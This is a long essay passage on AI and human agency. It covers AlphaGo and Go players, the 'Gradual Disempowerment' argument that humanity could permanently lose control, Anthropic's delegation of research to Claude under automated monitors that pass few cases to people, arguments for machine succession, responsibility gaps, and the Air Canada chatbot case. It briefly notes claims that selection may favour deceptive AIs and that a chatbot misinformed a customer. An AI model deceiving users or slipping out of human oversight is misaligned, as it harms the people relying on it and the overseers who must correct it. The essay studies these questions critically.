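Professional players of the board game Go have lived with superior machines for a decade. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean who had won 18 international titles, four games to one. Lee retired in 2019, at 36. He told the Yonhap news agency that even if he became the best player, there was an entity that nobody could defeat, and he later said he had stopped enjoying the game. He had other reasons to leave, including a long dispute with the Korean Go association, but his explanation fits the fear of no longer being the best judge.

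Other professional Go players improved after AlphaGo's victories. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined more than 5.8 million moves professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a Go program to estimate how much each move helped or hurt the player's chance of winning, compared with the move the program would have made. The quality of human moves had changed little for decades before AlphaGo's victories, then rose clearly. Players also departed from known sequences of moves more often, and their new moves tended to be good.

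A program graded the moves, so players could have raised their scores by memorising what programs recommend, especially in the opening, when positions recur. The novel moves suggest that players did more than memorise, but they could have learned from a computer some moves that were new in human games. Even so, professionals who studied with machines did not become worse at choosing moves on their own.

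In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong American amateur, beat a leading Go program in 14 of 15 games, so Lee was not entirely right about unbeatable machines either. Pelrine used a weakness that other researchers had found with a computer, but he played without computer help. A program that beats every professional under normal conditions can still make mistakes that a person would notice.

Go is a favourable case, however, because fans want to watch people play, so professionals still have work even though machines play better. The rules also prevent players from using machines during a match, so they have to keep practising. An accountant whose employer buys a program that does the work better may have no audience and get no practice.

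### Drifting into dependence

In E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live underground in separate cells, and a worldwide Machine brings them food, air, music and conversation. They came to rely on it willingly, because it was comfortable. Its engineers learned more and more about their own parts of it, but nobody understood the whole. When the music falters and the bathwater starts to smell, people complain, then get used to it. The apparatus that repairs the Machine also breaks down, and eventually the Machine stops. The people underground die, though a few others survive on the surface.

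Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, quoted a passage about this fear in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay published in *Wired* in 2000. The passage predicted that people would never hand machines power on purpose, but would let them make more and more decisions because the results were better. Eventually society would become too complicated for people to run, and turning the machines off would amount to suicide. Joy was disturbed to learn that the passage came from Theodore Kaczynski, who had killed three people with bombs in a campaign against modern technology, but he thought the argument deserved an answer. He proposed giving up some research in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics.

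John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid objected that Joy had described technology advancing by itself and left out how society responds. Public resistance, for example, had already slowed the spread of genetically modified food. This is a fair criticism of anyone who calls the drift inevitable. But people can resist a change only if they notice it while they can still reverse it.

The delegation rule helps explain why they might not. Suppose that pharmacists catch 90 per cent of dangerous prescriptions and a program catches 92 per cent, and that handing over the checks is as bad as missing another 5 per cent. The gain is only 2 percentage points, so the hospital should keep its pharmacists in charge. It tries the program for a few years anyway, and the pharmacists get so out of practice that they would now catch only 80 per cent. The gain from the program has risen to 12 percentage points, so under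 the same rule the hospital should now keep it. The program has not improved, but without it the hospital would miss more dangerous prescriptions than it did before the trial.

Grossarth and Grunwald (2026), in *Tragedies of Technology*, distinguish this gradual loss of agency from cases where a technology directly defeats its own purpose. Their main example of the second is the cockpit door. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, regulators required doors that nobody could force open from outside, and in 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot used one to lock out his captain before deliberately crashing the plane. Grossarth and Grunwald stress that such outcomes need not come from arrogance, since the designers may have had excellent reasons. A slow loss of control may never produce an event that, like a crash, alerts everyone to the mistake and makes them reconsider.

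### When institutions no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, turned the idea of drift into an argument about whole societies. They don't assume that any AI system rebels or plots to seize power. In outline, they argue as follows:

1. Competition rewards firms, states and individuals who delegate to AI.
2. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people's work, money and cooperation.
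3. As that need disappears, people lose influence over these institutions.
4. The institutions affect one another, so a loss of influence in one makes it harder to keep influence in the others.
5. People could therefore lose control of their future permanently.

A firm that insists on close human oversight may decide more slowly than its rivals. AI can also work without rest, and a company can copy it for the price of computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employers pay taxes on wages and must follow labour laws that don't apply to software. As people come to expect automation, they have less reason to learn the skills it will replace, which makes automation more likely.

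An industry can move away from human approval even if no manager changes their mind about it. Suppose half of an industry's output comes from firms that require human approval and grow by 2 per cent a year, and the other half comes from firms that don't require it and grow by 5 per cent. The first group's share of output would fall to 19 per cent after 50 years and about 5 per cent after a century.

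The claim that institutions need people is clearest in the economy. Kulveit and colleagues point out that around 60 per cent of American national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Companies sell coffee because people want it and can pay for it, and most people can pay because somebody needs their work. States have also needed taxpayers, soldiers and a public that mostly obeys the law without being forced, which gave even autocrats a reason to educate people and keep them reasonably content. Cultures depend on people too. An ideology that ruined everyone who adopted it would run out of followers, but it might survive if machines could spread it.

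When firms and states no longer need people, strikes and boycotts put less pressure on them. Governments that depend on taxes from AI companies have less reason to listen to voters. Companies can also use their profits to influence laws and public opinion, so voters may struggle to use one institution to fix problems in another.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay comfortable and may even grow richer, but they control less and less of what happens. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to get land, energy or food because machines can use those resources more profitably. Early prosperity would not mean the danger had passed. In a simplified model in their paper, wages rise at first and then collapse before machines can do every task.

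### Objections and replies

Some groups already have influence without being needed at work. Pensioners do little paid work, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live in countries whose governments still need everyone else, and that workers support pensions partly because they expect to draw one. That reply is partly convincing, but the example still suggests that law, habit and family loyalty can protect people long after employers stop needing them.

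Oil states provide a rough test of what happens when a government needs its people less, because their governments depend less on citizens' work and taxes. The political scientist Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that oil wealth tended to go with less democratic government. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found no general tendency for oil to make them more authoritarian. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This evidence suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government needs its people less. It can't show what happens when a government hardly needs them at all, since even oil states need soldiers, officials and police.

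Another objection is that AI systems could protect people's interests if designers made each one do what its user wants. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this is not enough, because firms would use such systems to compete and states would use them to keep control. But the systems might also warn voters about what was happening and help them act together. Whether they would depends largely on who can afford the best ones.

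*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two such scenarios, points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while people were still essential to some important work, they would keep their bargaining power. Progress might also outpace people's efforts to respond. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) warns that governance, education and methods of evaluating AI are already struggling to keep up.

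People can also forbid delegation even when the market rewards it. New Jersey has not let drivers pump their own petrol since 1949, and California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways in November 2026. Both bans were possible because nobody's survival depended on what they prohibited. On balance, Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to expect people's influence to weaken as institutions need them less, but weaker reasons to think it must vanish, because societies could entrench people's rights while governments still need them.

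### How much research Claude leads

AI companies are a good place to look for the pressure to delegate, because they can use their own products first. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reported that as of August the company's AI model, Claude, "leads" 26 per cent of AI research and development there, up from under 1 per cent in February.

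According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic used a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. Claude "leads" at AL4, where it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work was at least at AL3, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and none had reached AL5. So the figure does not mean that Claude chose a quarter of the company's research goals.

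Anthropic drew the figure from internal messages and documents, which its own models rated. A model might overestimate its part in a project, or miss work that people did without writing about it. The increase since February is probably more informative than the exact percentage, unless the models or the staff's record-keeping changed enough in those six months to explain the rise.

Researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, later examined Anthropic's data and interviewed its staff. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that much of the increase came from AI itself. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi gives their range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material, and METR says in its *Independent Assessment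 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Outsiders therefore have to take much of the conclusion on trust.

People at Anthropic still seem to have an advantage in deciding which problems matter, but it may be shrinking. gentic.news reports that the company tested whether people or models could pick the better next step in a research session. The best model beat the human choice 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent the following April.

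Supervision has changed as well. Mint reports that about 30,000 of Anthropic's AI agents were working at any one time in August, and that an automatic monitor checked every action before it took effect. Another automatic system flagged about 100,000 records a week for further review and passed about 50 of them to people. People who see so few cases depend on machines to decide what deserves their attention.

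The timing supports the claim that competition rewards delegation. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR was still making its assessment when Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down. Anthropic says it expects its figures would change if companies coordinated their pace. A firm that wants everyone to slow down but continues in the meantime is behaving as Kulveit and colleagues predict. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had commercial reasons to continue even without a close rival.

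### Welcoming a successor

Some people think machines should replace humanity and that there is little to fear in it. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described future machines as humanity's descendants, which would inherit human knowledge and culture instead of genes and do things that biological people never could. He thought people should give these machines every advantage and, like ageing parents, step aside when they had nothing more to contribute.

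The computer scientist Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on how machines learn from rewards, has argued since 2023 that people should prepare for this succession rather than resist it. He considers it inevitable, partly because no single authority governs the world or speaks for humanity. He says researchers will work out how intelligence works and will not stop at the human level, and he expects the most intelligent beings to gain the most resources and power over time. Sutton thinks people can choose to regard these machines as their offspring and take pride in them. This is almost the reverse of Promethean shame, because he sees an excellent product as a credit to its makers.

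Advocates of succession also have a serious moral argument. If a machine could think, feel and care about others as well as any person, preferring a human merely for being human would look like prejudice. People have often denied moral concern to those who deserved it, and they may do so again with machines.

However, neither Moravec's comparison nor Sutton's prediction shows that replacement would be good. Children don't usually need their parents to disappear, and most parents would object if they did. Power also doesn't always go to the most intelligent people, though a much larger gap in intelligence than the one between people might matter more. Even if succession were inevitable, that would be no reason to welcome it. Bostrom's fable about the dragon illustrates how people invent reasons to praise what they think they can't prevent.

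Dan Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition between companies and states to build the most effective systems will favor those that are best at spreading, which may make them selfish or deceptive. Humanity's successors might then inherit very little of what Moravec hoped to pass on.

Bernard Williams defended loyalty to humanity in his essay *The Human Prejudice*. He imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that the universe would be better without people. If a human agreed to help them, he thought, other humans could properly ask whose side that person was on. People can care about one another without believing that humans are objectively more important than other beings. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks humans have a duty to give way to machines, but it does not justify mistreating machines that can suffer.

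In a more cautious position, associated with the writer Dan Faggella, people would accept only a *worthy successor*, one that is conscious and able to go on creating new kinds of value. That rules out what Bostrom has called a Disneyland without children, a civilisation full of astonishing machines in which nobody feels anything. But scientists have no agreed test for machine consciousness, so people who handed over the world on this condition could not check whether their successors met it, and might not be alive to reverse the decision.

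## Whether responsibility can be handed over

If a person lets a machine make a choice and it does harm, the people hurt will want someone to explain it, apologise or pay. These duties may still fall to the person who handed over the choice, or they may fall to nobody. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that machines that learn would increasingly cause harm for which no person is responsible.

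### The argument for a gap

With an ordinary machine, responsibility follows control. If a man burns down his house with a candle that worked normally, he is responsible, but if the candle exploded, its maker is. The maker passes control to the user through an instruction manual, which describes what the machine will do. Sometimes neither the maker nor the user is responsible. Matthias imagines a NASA technician steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, when each radio signal takes 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody is at fault and society bears the loss.

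Matthias expects learning machines to make such cases common. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she had enough control over it, which means knowing the relevant facts and being able to act on them.
2. A machine that learns while in use changes its own rules, so its makers and users cannot fully predict or check what it will do.
3. They therefore lack enough control over some of the harm it causes.
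4. Nobody else had more control, and the machine is not the kind of thing that can be responsible.
5. So nobody is responsible for that harm.

One of his examples is a set of lifts in an office tower that learns where people are waiting. During a week-long conference on the 34th floor, it should leave idle lifts there, then stop when the conference ends. It can learn this only by trial and error, so mistakes are part of how it works. Suppose it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can say that the lifts had changed their own settings since the sale.

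Matthias argues that programmers lose control gradually. They can read and correct the rules in an older expert system, but they can only test a neural network from the outside, and if it keeps learning, the tests soon go out of date. Many current AI systems stop learning between updates, but their makers still cannot predict every output, so the argument does not depend on continuous learning.

Matthias doubts that human supervisors can close the responsibility gap. Some machines act too fast for anyone to follow, and others use more information than their supervisor has. He mentions a program that checks tissue samples for lung cancer, meant for remote areas without an experienced pathologist. If an expert were there to check every diagnosis, nobody would need the program. He also thinks society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

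### Weapons that choose their targets

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made a similar argument against autonomous weapons. He imagines an aircraft under AI control that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned, and it may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face a war-crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who could be charged when an AI does it.

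He considers three candidates for responsibility and rejects them all. The programmers built a machine to make its own choices, and may have warned the army that it would sometimes choose badly. The officer who sent it out did not pick the target and could not have predicted the attack. The machine picked the target, but it is hard to see how anyone could punish it.

Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical, because a war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it. An army that cannot meet this condition treats its enemies like vermin, he says, and the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He accepts that accidents in war sometimes leave nobody responsible, but he objects to weapons that would typically have this result.

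The argument works only for a machine with an unusual degree of autonomy, one that acts for reasons of its own, which excuses the officer, but falls short of being a responsible agent, which excuses the machine. Sparrow accepts that such machines would occupy a grey area. But children also act for reasons of their own without being fully responsible, and an officer who sent armed children into battle could not escape blame by pointing out that they had chosen their own targets. That combination makes the officer's decision to use them worse.

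Armies could require a person to approve each attack. Sparrow thinks this would work until battles became so fast that waiting for a person put an army at a disadvantage. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest instead that someone of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does. A general who did so would give the relatives somebody to hold to account. She could resign or accept punishment, but she could not tell them why the aircraft had attacked, which Sparrow thinks they are also entitled to know.

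### Tracing harm back to the people who used the machine

The most direct reply to Matthias is that people did have enough control, but at an earlier stage. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car when he hits someone, but he is responsible because he chose to drink and drive. Similarly, people who build or use a learning machine choose to expose others to its mistakes.

Matthias's own examples support this reply. The designers of the cancer program could not avoid every error, so they made false alarms more likely in order to miss fewer cancers. A healthy patient who is told she has cancer is harmed by a risk that the designers foresaw and accepted, probably for good reasons. Matthias argues that knowing how often a machine fails is no guarantee against its errors. That is true, but a hospital whose program misdiagnoses 3 per cent of patients can expect about 30 mistakes in 1,000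 cases, even if it cannot predict which patients they will affect. The hospital decides whether to use the program, what to tell patients and whether to set money aside for those it harms. Matthias concedes that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling risky lifts without a proper warning.

The gap is then much smaller, containing only cases in which everyone took reasonable care, the risk was worth taking and someone was harmed anyway. Vaccines have long seriously injured a few people in this way, and many governments compensate them without blaming anybody. Matthias (2004) discussed moral and legal responsibility together, but the law can require compensation when nobody is morally to blame. *From coder to creator* (Matthias, 2009) later proposed five criteria for treating machines as responsible in a purely legal sense.

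Tracing responsibility to the people with control can also be difficult in practice, because they may be able to resist anyone who tries to hold them to it. Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore the rules. If he is right, part of the problem is weak enforcement rather than a lack of people to hold responsible.

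### When nobody deserves blame

Another reply accepts that nobody may be to blame but denies that this leaves a gap. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), the philosopher Daniel Tigard argues that the practice of holding someone responsible is flexible and can adapt to new technology. People can hold a machine responsible in some of the ways they hold one another responsible, if the machine is a fitting target for them. If nobody and nothing is a fitting target of blame, then blame is inappropriate and its absence is not a gap. When lightning kills a walker, for example, people do not conclude that responsibility for her death is missing.

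The comparison with lightning is useful but incomplete, because people choose to deploy machines and profit from them. A person injured by a delivery robot can reasonably ask the company why it put the robot on the pavement, even if the company has a good answer. Tigard's point therefore applies better to blame than to answerability.

People may also want to punish someone even when nobody deserves it. John Danaher calls this mismatch a *retribution gap* and worries that it will lead people to pick scapegoats or lose trust in the law. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) mentions a possible example from Arizona, where people attacked other self-driving cars and harassed their passengers after the Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The attackers may have had other grievances against the cars, so this is weak evidence that they wanted revenge for her death.

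In *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, Gogoshin (2024) asks what people would lose if they could not blame anyone. Blame can discourage wrongdoing, teach people to notice moral reasons, and let victims demand acknowledgement. Gogoshin accepts that machines create responsibility gaps, but thinks that existing practices of blame are deeply flawed and that their real benefits do not depend on anyone deserving to suffer. A regulator could, for instance, take a fleet of faulty cars off the road without deciding whether any engineer was morally at fault. Other philosophers, including Ezio Di Nucci, go further and argue that some gaps are worth having.

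### Too many people to ask

Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that when AI causes an accident, too many people are usually responsible. He rejects the premise that responsibility requires control, at least when responsibility means answerability. In his view, a person is answerable for a harm if she caused it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm, even if she did nothing wrong.

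Kiener takes his main example from Bernard Williams. A lorry driver who is driving carefully runs over a child through bad luck. The driver does not deserve blame, but it would be callous of him to tell the parents that the accident had nothing to do with him. Kiener thinks the driver owes them an account of what happened and an assurance that he had taken care. The driver might need to say only that he did his best and could not have prevented it.

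Unlike a defendant under strict liability, the lorry driver can clear himself by showing that he drove carefully, but he still has to give that explanation. Some philosophers deny that he has to. David Shoemaker, for example, holds that people are answerable only for things that reflect their judgement, and the accident does not reflect the driver's judgement.

Kiener then replaces the driver with software. Carol designs a car that speeds up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fits tyres that save fuel but grip less well in the wet. One foggy day, the two decisions together cause a crash that neither would have caused alone. Kiener holds Carol and Dan answerable for it, along with any testers, regulators and safety consultants who contributed. He argues that one person's responsibility does not shrink because others are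 responsible too. Those who contributed more may have a stronger duty to answer for the crash, but those who contributed little still have one.

On Kiener's view, if technicians had trained the father's program on the wrong man's emails, the daughter's brother could demand an explanation from the technicians, from whoever mislabelled the emails, from the managers who chose the program and from the doctors who removed the ventilator. He could also demand one from his sister if she had relied on the program's prediction.

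This is a good reply to part of Matthias's argument. Matthias says that calling a person responsible can mean that she should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs, or that others would be right to resent or praise her. Kiener shows that there can be plenty of responsibility in the first sense even if nobody deserves resentment. But the brother might hear five people say they did their best and still not learn why his father died, because each knows only a small part of what happened. Institutions can reduce this problem by deciding in advance who must collect the explanations and pass them on.

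### Machines as corporations

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the philosopher Christian List says he thinks an AI system could be responsible for its decisions if it met conditions comparable to those for a company. A company can have aims, form judgements and act on them, and people hold it responsible for decisions that no single employee made. In earlier work, List and Philip Pettit set three conditions for this kind of responsibility. The company must face a choice that matters morally, be able to understand and judge the options, and have the control needed to choose between them.

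It is hard to establish whether any machine meets the condition about judgement, for the same reasons that a doctor would struggle to check a machine's moral advice. Unlike machines, corporations also own property from which they can pay, and have directors who can apologise or change how the company works. Fining a machine that had no money would achieve nothing. If the law made machines liable without requiring them to have funds or insurance, a company could set up a machine with no money to run its most dangerous business and avoid paying for the damage.

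Under List's comparison, even if a machine could be responsible, its owner might be responsible as well. A court that fines a bank can still send the bank's chief executive to prison.

### Blaming the machine, and blaming the nearest person

People who want to avoid blame have reason to pretend that there is a real gap in responsibility. In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2019), the philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham call this *agency laundering*. A person launders her agency by passing a decision through a machine that makes it look as if the decision was not hers, much as a criminal launders money by passing it through a business that makes it look honest. She credits the machine with a quality such as neutrality or accuracy, which discourages others from asking her to account for the result.

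The school district in Houston, Texas, rated teachers with a company's software, which estimated how much each teacher had improved pupils' test scores, and used the ratings in deciding whom to dismiss. Teachers could not check their ratings because the company kept its method secret. In 2017 a federal judge allowed them to pursue a claim that this denied them a fair procedure, and the district later agreed to stop dismissing teachers based on scores they could not verify. The district had chosen the software and decided how much its ratings should count, so it was responsible for the dismissals even though it could not explain the scores.

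People can use a machine without laundering their decisions, as long as they answer for them. The managers of the father's hospital would be answering for theirs if they told his son why they had chosen the program, how often it erred and why they had made it the default, but not if they told him only that the computer had decided.

People can also push responsibility onto an employee who had little of it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such an employee a *moral crumple zone* because the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for an accident, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. This protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. Elish developed the idea from cases such as Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice had blocked the plane's speed sensors,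 the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control. Public discussion concentrated on their mistakes, although years of automated flying had given them little practice at handling a plane in such conditions.

The fatal Uber crash in Arizona is a more disputed example. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company in 2019, but the next year they charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Federal investigators named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but also faulted Uber's weak safety procedures and poor oversight of its drivers. The company had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during self-driving and recently cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

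Vasquez was not simply a scapegoat, since she could have watched the road. The idea of a crumple zone still applies, because Uber had designed a job that people are known to do badly, and only the person doing it was prosecuted. By Kiener's argument against the pie model, Vasquez's fault does not reduce Uber's.

### How observers assign blame

These arguments concern whom people ought to hold responsible. Researchers have also tested whom they do hold responsible, and the results seem to conflict.

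Feier and colleagues tested whether people are punished less when they delegate to a machine than when they delegate to a person. At a German university, 149 participants each tried to solve ten visual puzzles, then chose whether to submit their own answers or a delegate's. In one group the delegate was another participant, and in the other it was an algorithm programmed to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. If a randomly selected answer was right, a different participant received a bonus. These potential recipients could raise or lower the decider's pay by up to 40 units, worth €4, and stated in advance what they would do in each possible case.

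| Possible delegate | Outcome | Average change in pay if the person used their own answers | Average change in pay if the person delegated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another participant | Failure | +7.29 | +8.26 | 0.97 |
| Algorithm | Failure | +8.53 | +12.96 | 4.43 |
| Another participant | Success | +20.28 | +20.94 | 0.66 |
| Algorithm | Success | +23.78 | +27.00 | 3.22 |

People who delegated to the algorithm and failed received about 44 cents more than people in the same group who failed by themselves. This was the only statistically clear difference in the table (p = 0.041). Feier and colleagues conclude that machines can help people avoid punishment.

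The evidence for this is weaker than it appears. On average, participants rewarded even those who had failed, so the leniency consists of a larger reward. Feier and colleagues tested each group separately and found a clear difference in the algorithm group but not in the other, which does not show that the groups differ from each other. Judging from the published p-values, the gap between 4.43 and 0.97 has a standard error of about 2.7, so chance could easily explain it. People who delegated to the algorithm also received more after a success, though this difference was less clear, so participants may simply have approved of using the algorithm, whatever the result. There is also no clear sign that people took advantage of any leniency, since 56 per cent delegated to the algorithm and 46 per cent to another person, a difference that could also be due to chance.

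*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) reports a larger experiment on advice. People could keep 100 points for themselves, or keep 60 and give 40 to a fund that offsets carbon emissions. Before choosing, some read advice to be selfish or generous, written by a person or by GPT-4. Then 633 Americans judged their choices. These judges could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment, and each point spent took three from the person being judged.

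Participants spent an average of 5.41 points punishing selfish people who had received no advice. When selfish people had followed advice to be selfish, this fell to 4.35 points if a person had written the advice and 4.33 if the AI had. When they had ignored advice to be generous, it rose to 6.21 points for advice from a person and 6.03 for advice from the AI. Punishment therefore depended on what the advice recommended and hardly at all on who wrote it. The study was large enough to rule out all but a small effect of the source, since the estimates for selfish advice allow a difference of at most about a third of a point in either direction.

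The same judges did assign slightly more responsibility to people who had followed the AI. On a scale from 0 (the decider is fully responsible) to 100 (the adviser is fully responsible), the average was 37.8 for selfish human advice and 35.7 for selfish AI advice. Leib and colleagues had not planned this comparison as a main test. They suggest that the difference may have been too small for people to pay for, or that asking people to divide responsibility drew their attention to the adviser, while asking them to punish only the decider did not.

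*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect in four experiments about a bank. Participants read that a team of two had made a harmful mistake with loan applications, such as discriminating against some customers. The team was either two people or a person and an AI system, and the story did not show which member was at fault. Participants then divided responsibility between the two on a scale from 0 to 100.

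In an experiment with 602 people, participants assigned a human employee 65 points of the responsibility for minor filing errors when the employee worked with an AI, and 54 when the employee worked with another human. The gap was similar for more serious mistakes. In an experiment with 302 people, participants who imagined doing the work themselves took 48 points of the responsibility with an AI partner and 41 with a human one, though they still assigned the AI slightly more than half.

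Nyilasy and colleagues think people see an AI as less free to act than a human colleague, and so expect the human to have questioned or overruled it. In the experiment that measured perceived autonomy, differences in it accounted for a little under half of the effect. But the researchers did not vary autonomy independently, so participants might have seen the human as more autonomous because they already believed that person was responsible. They also did not register their plans in advance, and participants were judging imaginary colleagues, with no consequences for themselves.

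### What might reconcile the experiments

The person being judged did something different in each experiment. In the German study, she handed over the whole task, and observers may have thought the algorithm's mistakes were beyond her control. In the advice study, she made the selfish choice herself, regardless of who or what had suggested it. In the bank experiment, she worked on the loans alongside the machine and might have caught its mistake. Observers may judge the person fairly consistently by what she could have done, and they may excuse her only when the machine leaves her little to do.

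The studies also make different comparisons. The clear result in the German study comes from comparing people who delegated to a machine with people who did the work themselves. The other two studies compare a machine with a human in the same role, and in both, people rated a person as slightly more responsible when her partner or adviser was an AI. This difference is easier to see when people split 100 points of responsibility between the two parties, because any points they withhold from the machine have to go to the human. A question about how much to punish the human does not force that choice.

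This explanation fits the results, but nobody has tested it. Researchers could have the same machine advise, share the work or take over completely, and measure both punishment and responsibility in each case. Someone who delegates to escape blame still risks criticism, as the observers in Gogoll and Uhl's experiment showed.

### How responsible overseers feel

An overseer's sense of responsibility can also affect how carefully she watches. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to monitor a simulated delivery drone that got into difficulty ten times. Each time, participants had seven seconds to choose one of six actions shown on the screen or reject them all. For some, a simulated AI had blocked two, four or five of the actions as unsafe.

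People with only one action left felt less responsible for a crash than everyone else. They also felt they had known less and contributed less to the outcome. Felt responsibility did not differ clearly between people with two, four and six actions. Faas and colleagues suggest that designers can remove bad actions without weakening an overseer's sense of responsibility, as long as she still has a meaningful choice. However, only people with a single action made better decisions than the rest, so in this study the restriction improved safety only when it left the overseer with nothing to decide.

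The researchers made every action in the final trial end in a crash, so that everyone would experience a failure before answering the questions about responsibility. People with two or more options felt more responsible than people with one, although neither group could have saved the drone. The feeling seems to have depended on the appearance of choice rather than actual control. This makes the result more worrying, because a company could give an overseer two useless buttons and leave her feeling guilty about an accident she couldn't have prevented. She would be a moral crumple zone and might agree that she deserved the blame.

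### An airline and an AI company

In November 2022, just after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. According to another page of the website, the airline did not give the reduction after travel, and it refused his application.

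Moffatt took Air Canada to a small claims tribunal in British Columbia. The airline argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him. In its 2024 decision, the tribunal said Air Canada was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It called this "a remarkable submission" and ruled that the chatbot was simply part of the website. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot's information was accurate, and that customers had no reason to trust one page of the site more than another. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

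Air Canada tried something close to agency laundering. It failed because the tribunal asked who had put the chatbot on the website rather than who had written its answer. The tribunal did not need to know how the chatbot worked or whether anyone could have predicted what it would say. The ruling does not bind other courts, and the case was easy in some respects, since the correct policy was on the airline's own website and the loss was money that the airline could repay.

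OpenAI had to answer in a different kind of forum, an Australian parliamentary hearing, in October 2026. A parliamentary committee can recommend new laws and publicly question a company about decisions that no customer has taken to court, but it cannot order the company to compensate anyone. Parliamentary privilege also generally prevents courts from using what a witness tells the committee to establish liability. This may encourage witnesses to be frank, but it also lets a company answer for its machine at a hearing without having to pay for any harm the machine has done.

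## Tragic choices: the case for decisions nobody answers for

Most philosophers who write about responsibility gaps want to close them or to show that they don't exist. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that people should sometimes welcome them. His argument makes three claims:

1. Many moral choices are tragic.
2. People cope with tragic choices by denying the tragedy, handing the choice to someone else or bearing it themselves, and each of these has a cost.
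3. A machine can take over such a choice without suffering from it, so delegating to a machine costs less than delegating to a person, provided people accept that nobody answers for the outcome.

### Moral claims that compete

Suppose a doctor has one ventilator and two patients, aged 50 and 80, who will each die without it. In a *tragic choice* like this, a person faces moral claims that she cannot all meet, so some wrong or loss remains whatever she does. The *moral remainder* is the claim she leaves unmet and the regret it warrants.

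Some philosophers deny that the doctor faces a real dilemma. One argument is that nobody has a duty to do the impossible, so she does no wrong by saving one patient when she can't save both. Another is that her duties only seem to conflict, and comparing the results shows which patient she has a duty to save. If saving the younger patient would produce more years of healthy life, she ought to save him and has no duty to save the other.

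Bernard Williams answered such arguments by comparing conflicts of belief with conflicts of desire. In Danaher's example of the first, a man who believes he married on a Friday finds that the date on the certificate was a Saturday, and drops his belief. In his example of the second, a man who wants to spend the summer both in Aruba and in New York goes to Aruba, but may still wish he had seen New York. Williams thought moral conflicts were like conflicts of desire. On this view, the doctor who saves the younger patient still had a duty to the older one.

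Regret alone does not prove that she failed in a duty, since someone who chooses a trip to Aruba over one to New York can regret missing New York without having wronged anyone. What people would expect of her afterwards is better evidence. If she walked past the dead man's family without a word because her calculation had been correct, most people would think she still owed them something.

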